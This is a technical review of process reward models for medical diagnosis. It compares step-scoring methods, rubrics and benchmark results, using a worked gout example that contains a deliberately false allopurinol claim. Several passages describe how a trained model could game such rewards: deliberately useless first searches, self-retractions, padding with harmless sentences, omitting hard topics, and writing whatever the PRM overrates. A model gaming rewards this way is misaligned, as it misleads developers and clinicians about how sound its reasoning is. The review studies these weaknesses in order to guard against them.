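A developer can measure the probability a model assigns to the reference answer before and after a step, instead of running rollouts and judging their endings. Miao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *C-MIG* to train a model that searches medical documents before making a diagnosis. They scored the documents the model found and its summaries of them, but the same calculation works for any reasoning step.

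The scoring model is frozen, meaning that its parameters don't change during training. If the reference answer $a$ has $L$ tokens, $a_1$ to $a_L$, its score in a context $I$ is the average log-probability of those tokens:

$$\ell(a \mid I) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l \mid I, a_{<l}).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen model and $a_{<l}$ is the part of the answer before token $l$. The gain from a step is the score with the step in the context minus the score without it. A positive gain means the step made the answer more probable.

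This method needs no sampling or judge, and it added about 3.4% to the time for each training step. It also avoids all-or-nothing grading. When the reference answer is "allergic rhinitis", exact matching gives no credit for "allergic sinusitis", but the related term may still raise the reference answer's probability.

With a model of 3 billion parameters, the method averaged 24.7 over four sets of diagnostic questions, compared with 22.2 for the best earlier method tested. The average was only 21.3 when the model in training scored its own steps instead of a frozen model scoring them. The size of the frozen model made little difference, since one with 32 billion parameters gave 25.2. A medical model of that size did no better than a general one.

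Miao and colleagues conclude that a scorer needs no medical expertise, because it only has to judge whether some information makes a given answer more likely. Such a scorer may be enough to improve final diagnoses, which is what their scores measure, but better diagnoses don't show that the gains were right for individual reasoning steps. They also report a correlation of 0.98 between the gain from summaries and diagnostic accuracy over the 180 training steps. Accuracy rose steadily during training, so any other quantity that rose with it would also have correlated strongly.

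A reward for gains can be gamed. If the first search is deliberately useless, the next one will look like a big improvement, so the researchers reward later searches only if the first one was helpful. Reasoning steps have the same problem. A chain could include the claim that the gout patient's kidneys can tolerate indomethacin, which makes prednisone less probable, and the claim could then be retracted. The retraction would be credited with a large gain for undoing the chain's own error.

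The method also depends on what the frozen model has learned and on the wording of a single reference answer. Miao and colleagues warn that the scorer's clinical blind spots can carry over into its scores. When a case has several good treatments, a step is also marked down for making a sound argument for a treatment other than the reference answer. For the gout patient, a step that recommends a steroid injection would probably lower the probability of the reference answer, "prednisone".

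### Rubrics applied to each step

A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge can mark as met or not met. If the criteria describe good reasoning in general, the developer can use the same list for every case without a reference answer. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) bases its rubric on the five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear clinical question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision.

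The model alternates between reasoning and searching for documents, and the judge applies only the criteria that fit each step. The opening step must pose a clear question, and a search must look for relevant evidence. Once the model has documents, it must appraise them and apply them to the patient. The answering step must review the decision.

Clinicians helped write 26 draft criteria, which the researchers tested on 300 reasoning chains. They merged criteria that gave nearly the same results, rewrote those that seldom applied, and removed those that the chains met more than 95% or less than 5% of the time. After three rounds and a final edit by a medical expert, 15 criteria were left.

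Removing criteria that almost every chain meets makes sense for training, because they rarely distinguish one step from another, but it could also remove important safety checks. If 3% of chains recommended a dangerous dose, the other 97% would meet a criterion against dangerous doses, and that criterion would be dropped. A developer who wants to label unsound steps should keep such criteria even if few chains fail them.

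Scoring individual steps worked better than giving one rubric score to the whole chain. The table shows average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks for two small models trained with different rewards.

| Reward | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Final answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Final answer and rubric score for the whole chain | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Final answer and rubric scores for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

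The researchers explain that a whole-chain score rewards or penalises an early search for things that happen later, such as a poor reading of the documents. These results support step-level scoring, but they don't show that rubrics can replace an answer key, because all three kinds of training still used the correct answers. The rubric also had a weight of only 0.05 alongside the reward for the final answer.

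Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria while still making unsupported claims. One of their examples also shows that a step can follow its evidence faithfully and still be out of date. In the example, a 12-year-old has leprosy with four skin patches. The trained model found guidance that patients with so few patches need two drugs, applied it to the child and rejected a three-drug treatment. The researchers present this as good reasoning, and it does follow the retrieved documents, but since 2018 the World Health Organization has recommended the three-drug combination for patients with few patches as well.

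Criteria can also be specific to a case. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) describes training data in which each case report comes with up to eight criteria. For a patient with a bulging artery in the upper arm, a response gets credit for recommending open surgery with a graft and for justifying the graft material. This is a practical way to grade a treatment plan, which can't be reduced to a single phrase. But the criteria come from how one team treated the patient, and another hospital might reasonably have chosen a different treatment.

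### The gout chain under two methods

Applying rubrics and probability gains to the same steps shows how they differ. Suppose a developer hides the options in the gout question and removes the letters from the chain. A judge with access to treatment guidelines marks each step on whether the guidelines support it, whether it fits this patient, and whether it helps decide how to treat his pain. Separately, a frozen model gives the probability of the reference answer, "prednisone", which starts at 0.10 with the question alone. The probabilities are invented, and for simplicity the answer is a single token.

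| Step | Criteria met | Probability after the step | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. This is an acute attack of gout. | 3 of 3 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 2. Indomethacin could further damage his kidneys. | 3 of 3 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| 3. Patients with kidney disease must never take allopurinol. | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 4. Prednisone calms the inflammation without straining the kidneys. | 3 of 3 | 0.95 | 1.06 |

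The rubric separates the false step from the others. Step 3 meets the criterion of fitting the patient because it concerns a patient with kidney disease, but it contradicts the guidelines and is irrelevant to his pain. A developer who used probability gains and accepted any positive value would label step 3 as good. Raising the cutoff to 0.5 would reject it, but also the correct diagnosis in step 1, which gains little because the frozen model already predicts gout from the crystals in the question.

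Step 4 has the largest gain mainly because it states the answer. The sentence "Prednisone is the answer" alone would probably score about as well, though it gives no reason.

The rubric's advantage depends on which guidelines the judge can read. If they covered only the treatment of acute attacks, they might not mention allopurinol in kidney disease. The judge would then have to rely on its own knowledge and could repeat the chain's mistake. Labelling by probability gain doesn't need guidelines, but it would accept a false claim that makes prednisone more likely, even if guidelines were available.

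### No reference at all

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train a PRM without step labels, reference answers or rubrics. Their method relies on a language model's own estimate of whether a step is correct. So far they have tested it only in mathematics.

They put a plus or minus sign after each step and measure how probable the language model finds each sign. Let $p_t^+$ be the probability of a plus after step $t$ and $p_t^-$ the probability of a minus. The score for the claim that the first error is at step $j$ is

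$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+.$$

The score for the claim that the chain has no errors is the sum of $\log p_t^+$ over all the steps. The method selects the claim with the highest score.

Suppose a language model assigns "plus" probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.90 to the four steps of the gout chain. The score for a first error at step 3 is −0.99, and the score for no error is higher, at −0.69, so the method would accept the whole chain. If the model contained more information about allopurinol and gave step 3 a "plus" probability of only 0.20, the scores would be −0.29 for a first error at step 3 and −1.79 for no error, and the method would find the error.

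Scoring one chain at a time in this way is close to using an ordinary judge model. Gadetsky and colleagues improve on it by scoring many chains together in one context, so that the language model can compare them. They then train a PRM to find error positions with a high joint score. This score can become very high when every chain gets the same label, regardless of where the errors actually are, so they had to add a correction.

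On four sets of mathematics problems, the trained PRM was better at finding the first error than the same language model judging one chain at a time. Its F1 score was 58.3 against the language model's 49.8 on grade-school problems, and 39.8 against 26.6 on the hardest set. It was also about as good as PRMs trained with labels at choosing the best of eight solutions, averaging 60.1% accuracy against their 60.0% to 60.8%. But that test hardly distinguishes between PRMs, since they all scored within a point of one another. The researchers note that their PRM may be worse than the best supervised ones at locating errors and still be useful for choosing answers. However, locating errors is what matters to someone who wants to know which steps are medically sound.

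This method is likely to be harder to apply to medicine than to mathematics. A reader can often check a line of algebra against the line before it, but nothing in the gout case shows that the allopurinol claim is false, so the language model must have learned this in training. If its training text often repeated the warning against allopurinol in kidney disease, the model would rate the false step as plausible, and a PRM trained on that rating would learn the same misconception.

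The closest medical evidence is discouraging. When Zhou and colleagues tested a judge without giving it expert reasoning, it barely agreed with the experts and gave every model high marks. That judge didn't use joint scoring, which raised F1 by 8.5 to 13.3 points in mathematics, so an unsupervised PRM might do better. But comparing chains can't supply a medical fact that the language model never learned, and if every chain repeats a false claim, the comparison may make that claim look more credible.

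## Testing the labels and the reward model trained on them

Developers usually test a PRM by having it choose answers to exam questions and counting how many match the key. If the labels came from rollouts, this test is circular, because developers use an answer key both to label the steps and to grade the PRM's choices. A PRM that has learned to predict which chains will match a key will do well, whether or not the steps in those chains are sound.

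### What exam accuracy can hide

A PRM can do well at best-of-N even if it can't distinguish sound steps from false ones. It could ignore the steps, work out its own answer to each question, and give a score of 1 to every chain that ends on that answer and 0 to the rest. If 85% of its answers are right, and at least one chain ends on each of its answers, best-of-N will be right 85% of the time. None of the real PRMs below does that well on MedQA.

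A stricter PRM could do worse on the same test. Suppose every chain that reaches prednisone in the gout question includes the false claim about allopurinol. A PRM that gave all of these chains a low score for that claim might not rank them above the chains that end on indomethacin, which would lower its accuracy on the exam.

Labels from a judge model are less circular, but the judge that Yun and colleagues used for Med-PRM also had access to the keyed answer. Faulty keys add to the problem, because a PRM that correctly gives sound reasoning a high score loses marks on questions where the key is wrong.

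### Choosing answers on MedQA

Yun and colleagues sampled 64 chains per question from Llama 3.1 8B and compared several PRMs on the same chains. Two of their PRMs were trained on rollout labels, one using soft labels and the other using hard labels. They also tested the MedS3 PRM and their own PRM, which was trained on the judge's labels. For every PRM, a chain's score was its lowest step score.

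They chose answers by best-of-N and by weighted voting, which adds up the scores $r_j$ of all the chains that end on the same answer and picks the answer with the largest total:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{j:\,a_j = a} r_j.$$

Suppose three gout chains choose indomethacin, with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and two choose prednisone, with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. Self-consistency picks indomethacin by three votes to two. Best-of-N also picks indomethacin, because the chain with the highest score, 0.9, chose it. Weighted voting picks prednisone, because its scores add up to 1.5 and indomethacin's add up to 1.1.

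The table gives accuracy on four-option MedQA. The first row shows what a PRM would achieve if its scores carried no information. Best-of-N would then pick a chain at random, and weighted voting with equal scores is the same as self-consistency.

| Source of the scores | Best-of-N | Weighted voting |
|---|---:|---:|
| No information | 68.79% | 74.86% |
| PRM trained on soft labels | 72.19% | 75.49% |
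| PRM trained on hard labels | 71.09% | 75.33% |
| MedS3's PRM | 70.15% | 73.84% |
| PRM trained on the judge's labels | 76.98% | 78.24% |

With best-of-N, both rollout-trained PRMs did better than a random choice but worse than self-consistency. Only the PRM trained on the judge's labels beat self-consistency, by 27 questions. Best-of-N is a hard test because a single chain with an undeserved high score can make the final answer wrong, and with 64 chains there are many chances for that.

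Weighted voting makes the rollout-trained PRMs look much better, since they now beat self-consistency, but most of their accuracy comes from the vote. Out of 1,273 questions, the soft-label PRM gained only 8 over self-consistency and the hard-label PRM 6, which could easily be chance. The PRM trained on the judge's labels gained 43. Reporting only weighted voting could therefore make a nearly useless PRM look like a success, so developers should always report self-consistency next to it.

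The ranking also depends on which model writes the chains. With chains from UltraMedical, a medical model of the same size, the hard-label PRM reached 76.28% with best-of-N, slightly above self-consistency (75.63%) and only 0.14 points below the PRM trained on the judge's labels. With weighted voting, the PRM trained on the judge's labels was again clearly ahead, at 79.87%, compared with 77.14% for the soft-label PRM and 76.90% for the hard-label PRM.

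These results favour the judge's labels, but they don't show that the judge's advantage comes from recognising sound steps. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answers 87.5% of the same test questions correctly by itself, so its labels may contain more medical knowledge. Med-PRM also receives retrieved documents when it scores a chain. Yun and colleagues tested a version without documents, and it still beat the rollout-trained PRMs, so retrieval explains only part of the difference.

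### Open-ended diagnosis

Yun and colleagues also used two sets of cases from AgentClinic, a benchmark of simulated consultations, and removed the dialogue. The model reads all the findings at once and names a diagnosis without answer options. One set comes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and the other from MedQA. The table shows the results for chains from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Source of the scores | NEJM, best-of-N | NEJM, weighted | MedQA cases, best-of-N | MedQA cases, weighted |
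|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-consistency, no PRM | 49.2% | 49.2% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Soft labels | 51.7% | 50.8% | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Hard labels | 48.3% | 51.7% | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| MedS3's PRM | 49.2% | 54.2% | 78.0% | 76.6% |
| Judge's labels | 57.5% | 53.3% | 76.6% | 77.1% |

No PRM is best in all four columns. The one trained on the judge's labels leads by a wide margin on the NEJM cases with best-of-N, but MedS3's PRM leads in two columns. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 120 NEJM cases and 214 MedQA cases. If those sizes are right, the largest lead over self-consistency is 10 cases, MedS3's lead over Med-PRM in the third column is 3 cases, and the 95% interval around 57.5% runs from about 49% to 66%.

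Gemini 2.0 Flash graded these answers and had also labelled Med-PRM's training steps. It only had to compare each diagnosis with a reference, which is easier than judging a step, but it could make some of the same mistakes as the PRM it helped to train. Using a different grader would remove that doubt.

Choosing among more samples may also help less when questions have no answer options. In *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026), self-consistency raised correctness on PubMedQA from 0.656 to 0.679, and best-of-N raised it to 0.688. On CareQA, self-consistency did worse than every other method, including the baseline. On CECMed, both methods scored only slightly above the baseline and had the highest hallucination rates.

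### Why two tests of MedS3 disagree

Jiang and colleagues tested MedS3 on 11 datasets and got much better results for it than Yun and colleagues did. They sampled 32 chains per question and used best-of-N to compare three rules for turning rollout values into labels: the usual hard label, a hard label that also takes account of neighbouring steps, and their own rule, which penalises falling values.

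| Label rule | Average of 11 datasets | Five-option MedQA |
|---|---:|---:|
| No PRM, one answer per question | 68.40% | 67.09% |
| Hard label | 69.98% | 68.97% |
| Hard label with neighbouring steps | 70.93% | 66.77% |
| MedS3 rule | 73.10% | 72.97% |

The MedS3 rule has a clear lead on MedQA, but the averages are less precise than they look. The results on the drug-dose dataset are consistent with a test of only 23 questions, yet that dataset counts as much in the average as MedQA, which has 1,273. A single drug-dose question therefore moves the average by 0.4 points, over a third of the gap between the two hard labels. The starting point for training also mattered. When the PRM was trained from the MedS3 model as it was before preference training, the MedS3 rule averaged only 70.31%.

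Some of the lead at 32 chains may also be due to luck. Going from 16 chains to 32 raised the MedS3 average by 1.5 points, while every other doubling between 2 and 64 added at most 0.7.

The two papers' results differ on which way of choosing answers best suits MedS3's PRM. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, best-of-N averaged 73.10%, self-consistency 70.81% and weighted voting 69.63%. In the rerun by Yun and colleagues with Llama's chains, the order was reversed. Over seven datasets, weighted voting averaged 70.91%, self-consistency 70.03% and best-of-N 68.79%.

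A likely reason is that Jiang and colleagues tested the PRM on chains from the MedS3 model, and the PRM had started training as a copy of that model. In the rerun it scored chains from Llama, which reasons in a different style. The datasets and the number of chains also differed, so the averages aren't comparable. But even on five-option MedQA, the rerun gave only 65.99% with best-of-N. The main comparison by Yun and colleagues, which seems to use chains from MedS3 itself, gave 68.42%, still well below 72.97%. They may have used an earlier release or different sampling settings.

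Jiang and colleagues say weighted voting did poorly because their PRM gives low scores to chains that reach the right answer through incorrect steps, which reduces the right answer's share of the vote. If so, exam accuracy fell because the PRM penalized faulty reasoning, which is what a clinician would want. But they would have to read the low-scoring chains to confirm this, and the rerun doesn't show the same pattern.

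They also had GPT-4o rate how reasonable and coherent the responses were, which tests the reasoning and not just the answer. MedS3 got the highest ratings of the models compared. However, they told GPT-4o in the prompt that the final answer was correct, which could lead it to give higher ratings to responses with false steps.

### The PRM as a training reward

Training a model to earn high scores from a PRM tests the PRM harder than using it to choose among finished chains, because the model can learn to produce whatever the PRM overrates. Fan and colleagues trained a model this way with Med-PRM after finding that majority-vote rewards failed on multiple-choice questions. Their method samples a group of chains for each question and scores every step with Med-PRM. A chain's reward is its lowest step score, or zero if the program can't extract an answer. Training then makes the model more likely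 to write chains like those with above-average rewards in their group. The questions come from the test set, but the training doesn't use their answer keys.

Training Llama 3.1 8B with the lowest step score as the reward raised its average accuracy on five-option MedQA by 8.5 percentage points, and the reward levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.75. When the researchers used the average step score instead, the reward climbed to nearly 1.0, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below where it had started.

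The gout chain shows the difference between using the average step score and using the lowest. Suppose its four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, with the 0.2 for the claim about allopurinol. The average is 0.73. If the model adds four harmless sentences that score 0.95 each, such as ones repeating the patient's symptoms, the average rises to 0.84 even though the false claim is still there. The lowest score stays at 0.2 until the model corrects or removes the claim.

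The lowest step score protects against padding but not against omissions, which can also be a problem. For example, a model could raise its lowest score by never mentioning the patient's kidneys, because only the steps it writes are scored.

With 16 chains per question at test time, the trained Llama averaged 74.9% over four datasets by majority vote, compared with 70.0% for the untrained model when Med-PRM chose the answers by best-of-N. Training with the PRM worked better than using it for best-of-N in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In a model with 1.7 billion, best-of-N did better (63.3% against 61.4%), probably because a model that small can't write much better reasoning however it is rewarded.

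Fan and colleagues also froze the model trained on five-option MedQA and tested it on other datasets. It gained 6.6 points on DDXPlus, a set of diagnostic cases, but only 1.1 on MedMCQA. The largest gain, 9.4 points, was on four-option MedQA. They count this as an unseen dataset, but it contains the same questions with one distractor removed, so the gain is weak evidence of generalisation. All the tests were multiple-choice, and no clinician checked whether the reasoning steps had become sounder.

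A related experiment shows how circularity can return even without an exam key. In *Breaking Failure Cascades*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained models on open-ended questions about medical images, using GPT-5-mini to judge each reasoning step. A step counted as valid if it matched the expert's reasoning or helped to reach the correct answer. Their method raised average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 points across four models compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The share of reasoning chains whose first invalid step came early fell from 58.6% before training to 13.4% after it.

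The second result is less convincing than it sounds because GPT-5-mini also measured it, using the same criteria as the reward, and graded the final answers too. Jung and colleagues found that its judgements agreed well with human ones, but this agreement can fall once a model has trained against the judge. People should therefore check it again on chains from the trained model.

### Finding errors that someone inserted

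MedPRMBench, the set of chains reviewed by 86 physicians, tests soundness more directly. Zheng and colleagues gave each of its 6,500 test questions one correct chain and one with inserted errors, and a PRM has to mark every step as correct or wrong.

Med-PRM did poorly here. It caught 83.8% of the wrong steps but accepted only 39.9% of the correct ones in the same chains. GPT-5.4, the best general model tested, caught 79.0% of the wrong steps and accepted 74.3% of the correct ones. Zheng and colleagues' own PRM, trained on similar chains, caught 75.7% of the wrong steps and accepted 95.2% of the correct ones.

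In these figures, a step counts as wrong if its score is below 0.5. A PRM that gives low scores to nearly everything can still rank chains well, and best-of-N only needs the ranking. This helps to explain why Med-PRM does so much better at choosing answers. The next table compares the two PRMs on both tasks. Its last two columns show the change from self-consistency on four-option MedQA, with 64 chains from Llama 3.1 8B.

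| PRM | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps accepted | Best-of-N | Weighted voting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | 39.9% | +2.12 | +3.38 |
| Trained on MedPRMBench | 75.7% | 95.2% | −2.04 | +1.02 |

The PRM that is much better at telling wrong steps from correct ones is worse at choosing exam answers. Best-of-N selection with this PRM scored lower than self-consistency in five of six comparisons across three models and two exams. This is the strongest evidence here that exam accuracy and step checking are different skills. A developer who compared the two PRMs only on MedQA would choose the one that rejects most correct steps.

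One weakness of the comparison is that the second PRM was trained on the same kinds of inserted errors that the benchmark contains, so it may have learned to recognise the way language models write such errors. But it transferred fairly well to mathematics without further training, which suggests that it learned more than that. On ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with human step labels, it ranked fourth of ten PRMs, and the other nine were all trained on mathematics. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, however, that inserted errors may differ from those models make on their own.

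Results by error type are more useful than the overall score. The trained PRM caught 97.5% of altered numbers but only 67.2% of false medical facts, the category that includes the allopurinol claim. It caught 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites (steps that later reasoning depends on). Better data can help, since adding training chains with missing safety checks raised the share of these errors it caught by 20 points.

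The benchmark also has a subset of 700 chains whose errors are mild and leave the final answer unchanged. Eight of nine leading general models did worse on it than on the full test, by 1.5 points on average. Because the errors in this subset have both properties, it isn't clear which one made them harder to find.

Physician review improved the training labels as well as the test. When Zheng and colleagues trained the PRM on unreviewed labels, the share of wrong steps it caught was 6.6 percentage points lower. The PRM also raised at least one false alarm on 5.6% of the fully correct chains, compared with 2.1% when trained on reviewed labels.

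### Step labels outside mathematics

If a PRM isn't clearly better at choosing answers, a developer could skip step labels and train an outcome reward model, which needs only the answer key. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the two across 14 subjects, including health and law, in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They tested two versions of each, one that gives a score directly and one that first writes a critique of the chain.

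In mathematics, with human step labels, the direct-scoring PRM beat the direct-scoring outcome model, as in earlier work by Lightman and colleagues. Across the 14 subjects, the two performed about equally. Among the models that write critiques, the outcome version gave the best results overall and the PRM fell behind. On MedQA, with 16 chains per question, both critique-writing models beat the direct-scoring ones. Of the two critique-writing models, the outcome version did better than the PRM on chains from one small model and about as well on chains from another.

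Lee and colleagues give noisy labels as one of two reasons why step scores may do worse outside mathematics. People labelled the mathematical steps, but Llama 3.1 70B labelled those in the other subjects. When the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the human labels, the direct-scoring PRM got much worse. Their step labels didn't come from rollouts, so the study doesn't directly test the method in this report.

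The other reason is the length of the chains. Suppose a PRM wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, and rejects a chain if it rejects any step. It will accept 77% of sound five-step chains but only 36% of sound twenty-step chains. In the experiments, both kinds of PRM got worse at predicting correct answers as chains grew longer, while the outcome models declined less.

PRMs did especially badly on chains that contain an error but still reach the right answer, which made up 15.3% of the mathematical test. Some of these chains correct the error, and a PRM is wrong to reject them. Others may never correct it, like the gout chain. The test counts rejection as a mistake in both cases because it checks only the final answer. The results are therefore a good reason to prefer an outcome model for picking exam answers, but not for finding unsound steps.

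Lee and colleagues include a simple check for whether a model judges only the answer. They kept the last step of each chain and replaced the earlier steps with steps from other chains. The outcome models then did much worse, so they had been using the reasoning. The hypothetical PRM that solves the question itself would fail this check, because its scores wouldn't change.

### An acceptance procedure

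Before using a set of labels or a PRM trained on them, a developer should test it on questions set aside in advance. The training data should not include these questions or versions of them with different options. The developer should also decide what results would be good enough before running the test, because it is tempting to lower the standard after seeing them. The control runs on the completer come before the labelling.

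**Clinicians should read a sample of steps.** A reasonable start is 200 steps labelled good and 200 labelled bad, with at most one step from each chain so that the results are independent. Two clinicians should judge each step, seeing the steps before it but not its label or the other's verdict, and a third can settle disagreements. If 24 of the 200 steps labelled good are unsound, the false-positive share is 12%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 17%. The developer should report this share separately for chains that reach the keyed answer, where rollout labels are least able to reveal an error. The PRM should score the same steps, since it may correct some wrong labels and add mistakes of its own.

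**Developers can test the PRM on right-answer chains with known errors.** Each test item is a pair of chains that end on the same correct answer and differ in one claim. For the gout question, one chain could include the claim that doctors usually start allopurinol at a low dose in kidney disease, and the other the claim that kidney patients must never take it. The PRM passes if it scores the sound version of the step higher. With 100 pairs, a PRM that can't tell the versions apart will get between 40 and 60 right about 95% of the time, so a result of 58 would be very little evidence that it can. The pairs should cover false facts, invented test results and missing safety checks, with scores reported separately for each. A missing safety check leaves no step to compare, so the developer has to compare the scores of whole chains. Some errors should come from the clinicians' sample, because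 inserted errors may be easier to spot.

The developer can group questions by difficulty, measured by how often the completer finds the answer without any steps, and report the label errors for each group. In Yun and colleagues' small comparison with clinicians, rollout labels agreed with the clinicians much less on hard questions. Difficulty also matters when comparing ways of choosing an answer. If all 64 chains for a question agree, as they often do on easy questions, every method picks the same answer, so only questions where the chains disagree can distinguish a good PRM from a useless one. A clinician should check the answer keys of the hardest group first, since wrong keys are most likely there.

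One test should remove the answer options, so that the model has to name a diagnosis or treatment itself. The grader should accept every answer that clinicians consider reasonable. It should not be the model that labelled the steps, and a clinician should check some of the grader's verdicts. Measuring an accuracy near 60% to within 3 points takes about 1,000 cases, many more than the 120 NEJM cases from AgentClinic. The reward model should be compared with self-consistency, a randomly chosen chain and an outcome reward model trained on the same chains. Answers that mean the same thing but are worded differently need to be grouped before the vote, or self-consistency will look worse than it is.

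A PRM can pass some of these tests and fail others, and its use should depend on which ones it passes. If it beats self-consistency but can't separate the pairs of right-answer chains, a developer can use it to choose exam answers but shouldn't present its step scores to a doctor as a check on the reasoning. If it separates the pairs but chooses answers badly, it may still be useful for flagging steps that a clinician should read. False alarms matter a lot in that use, because a clinician who finds that most flagged steps are correct will soon stop reading them.
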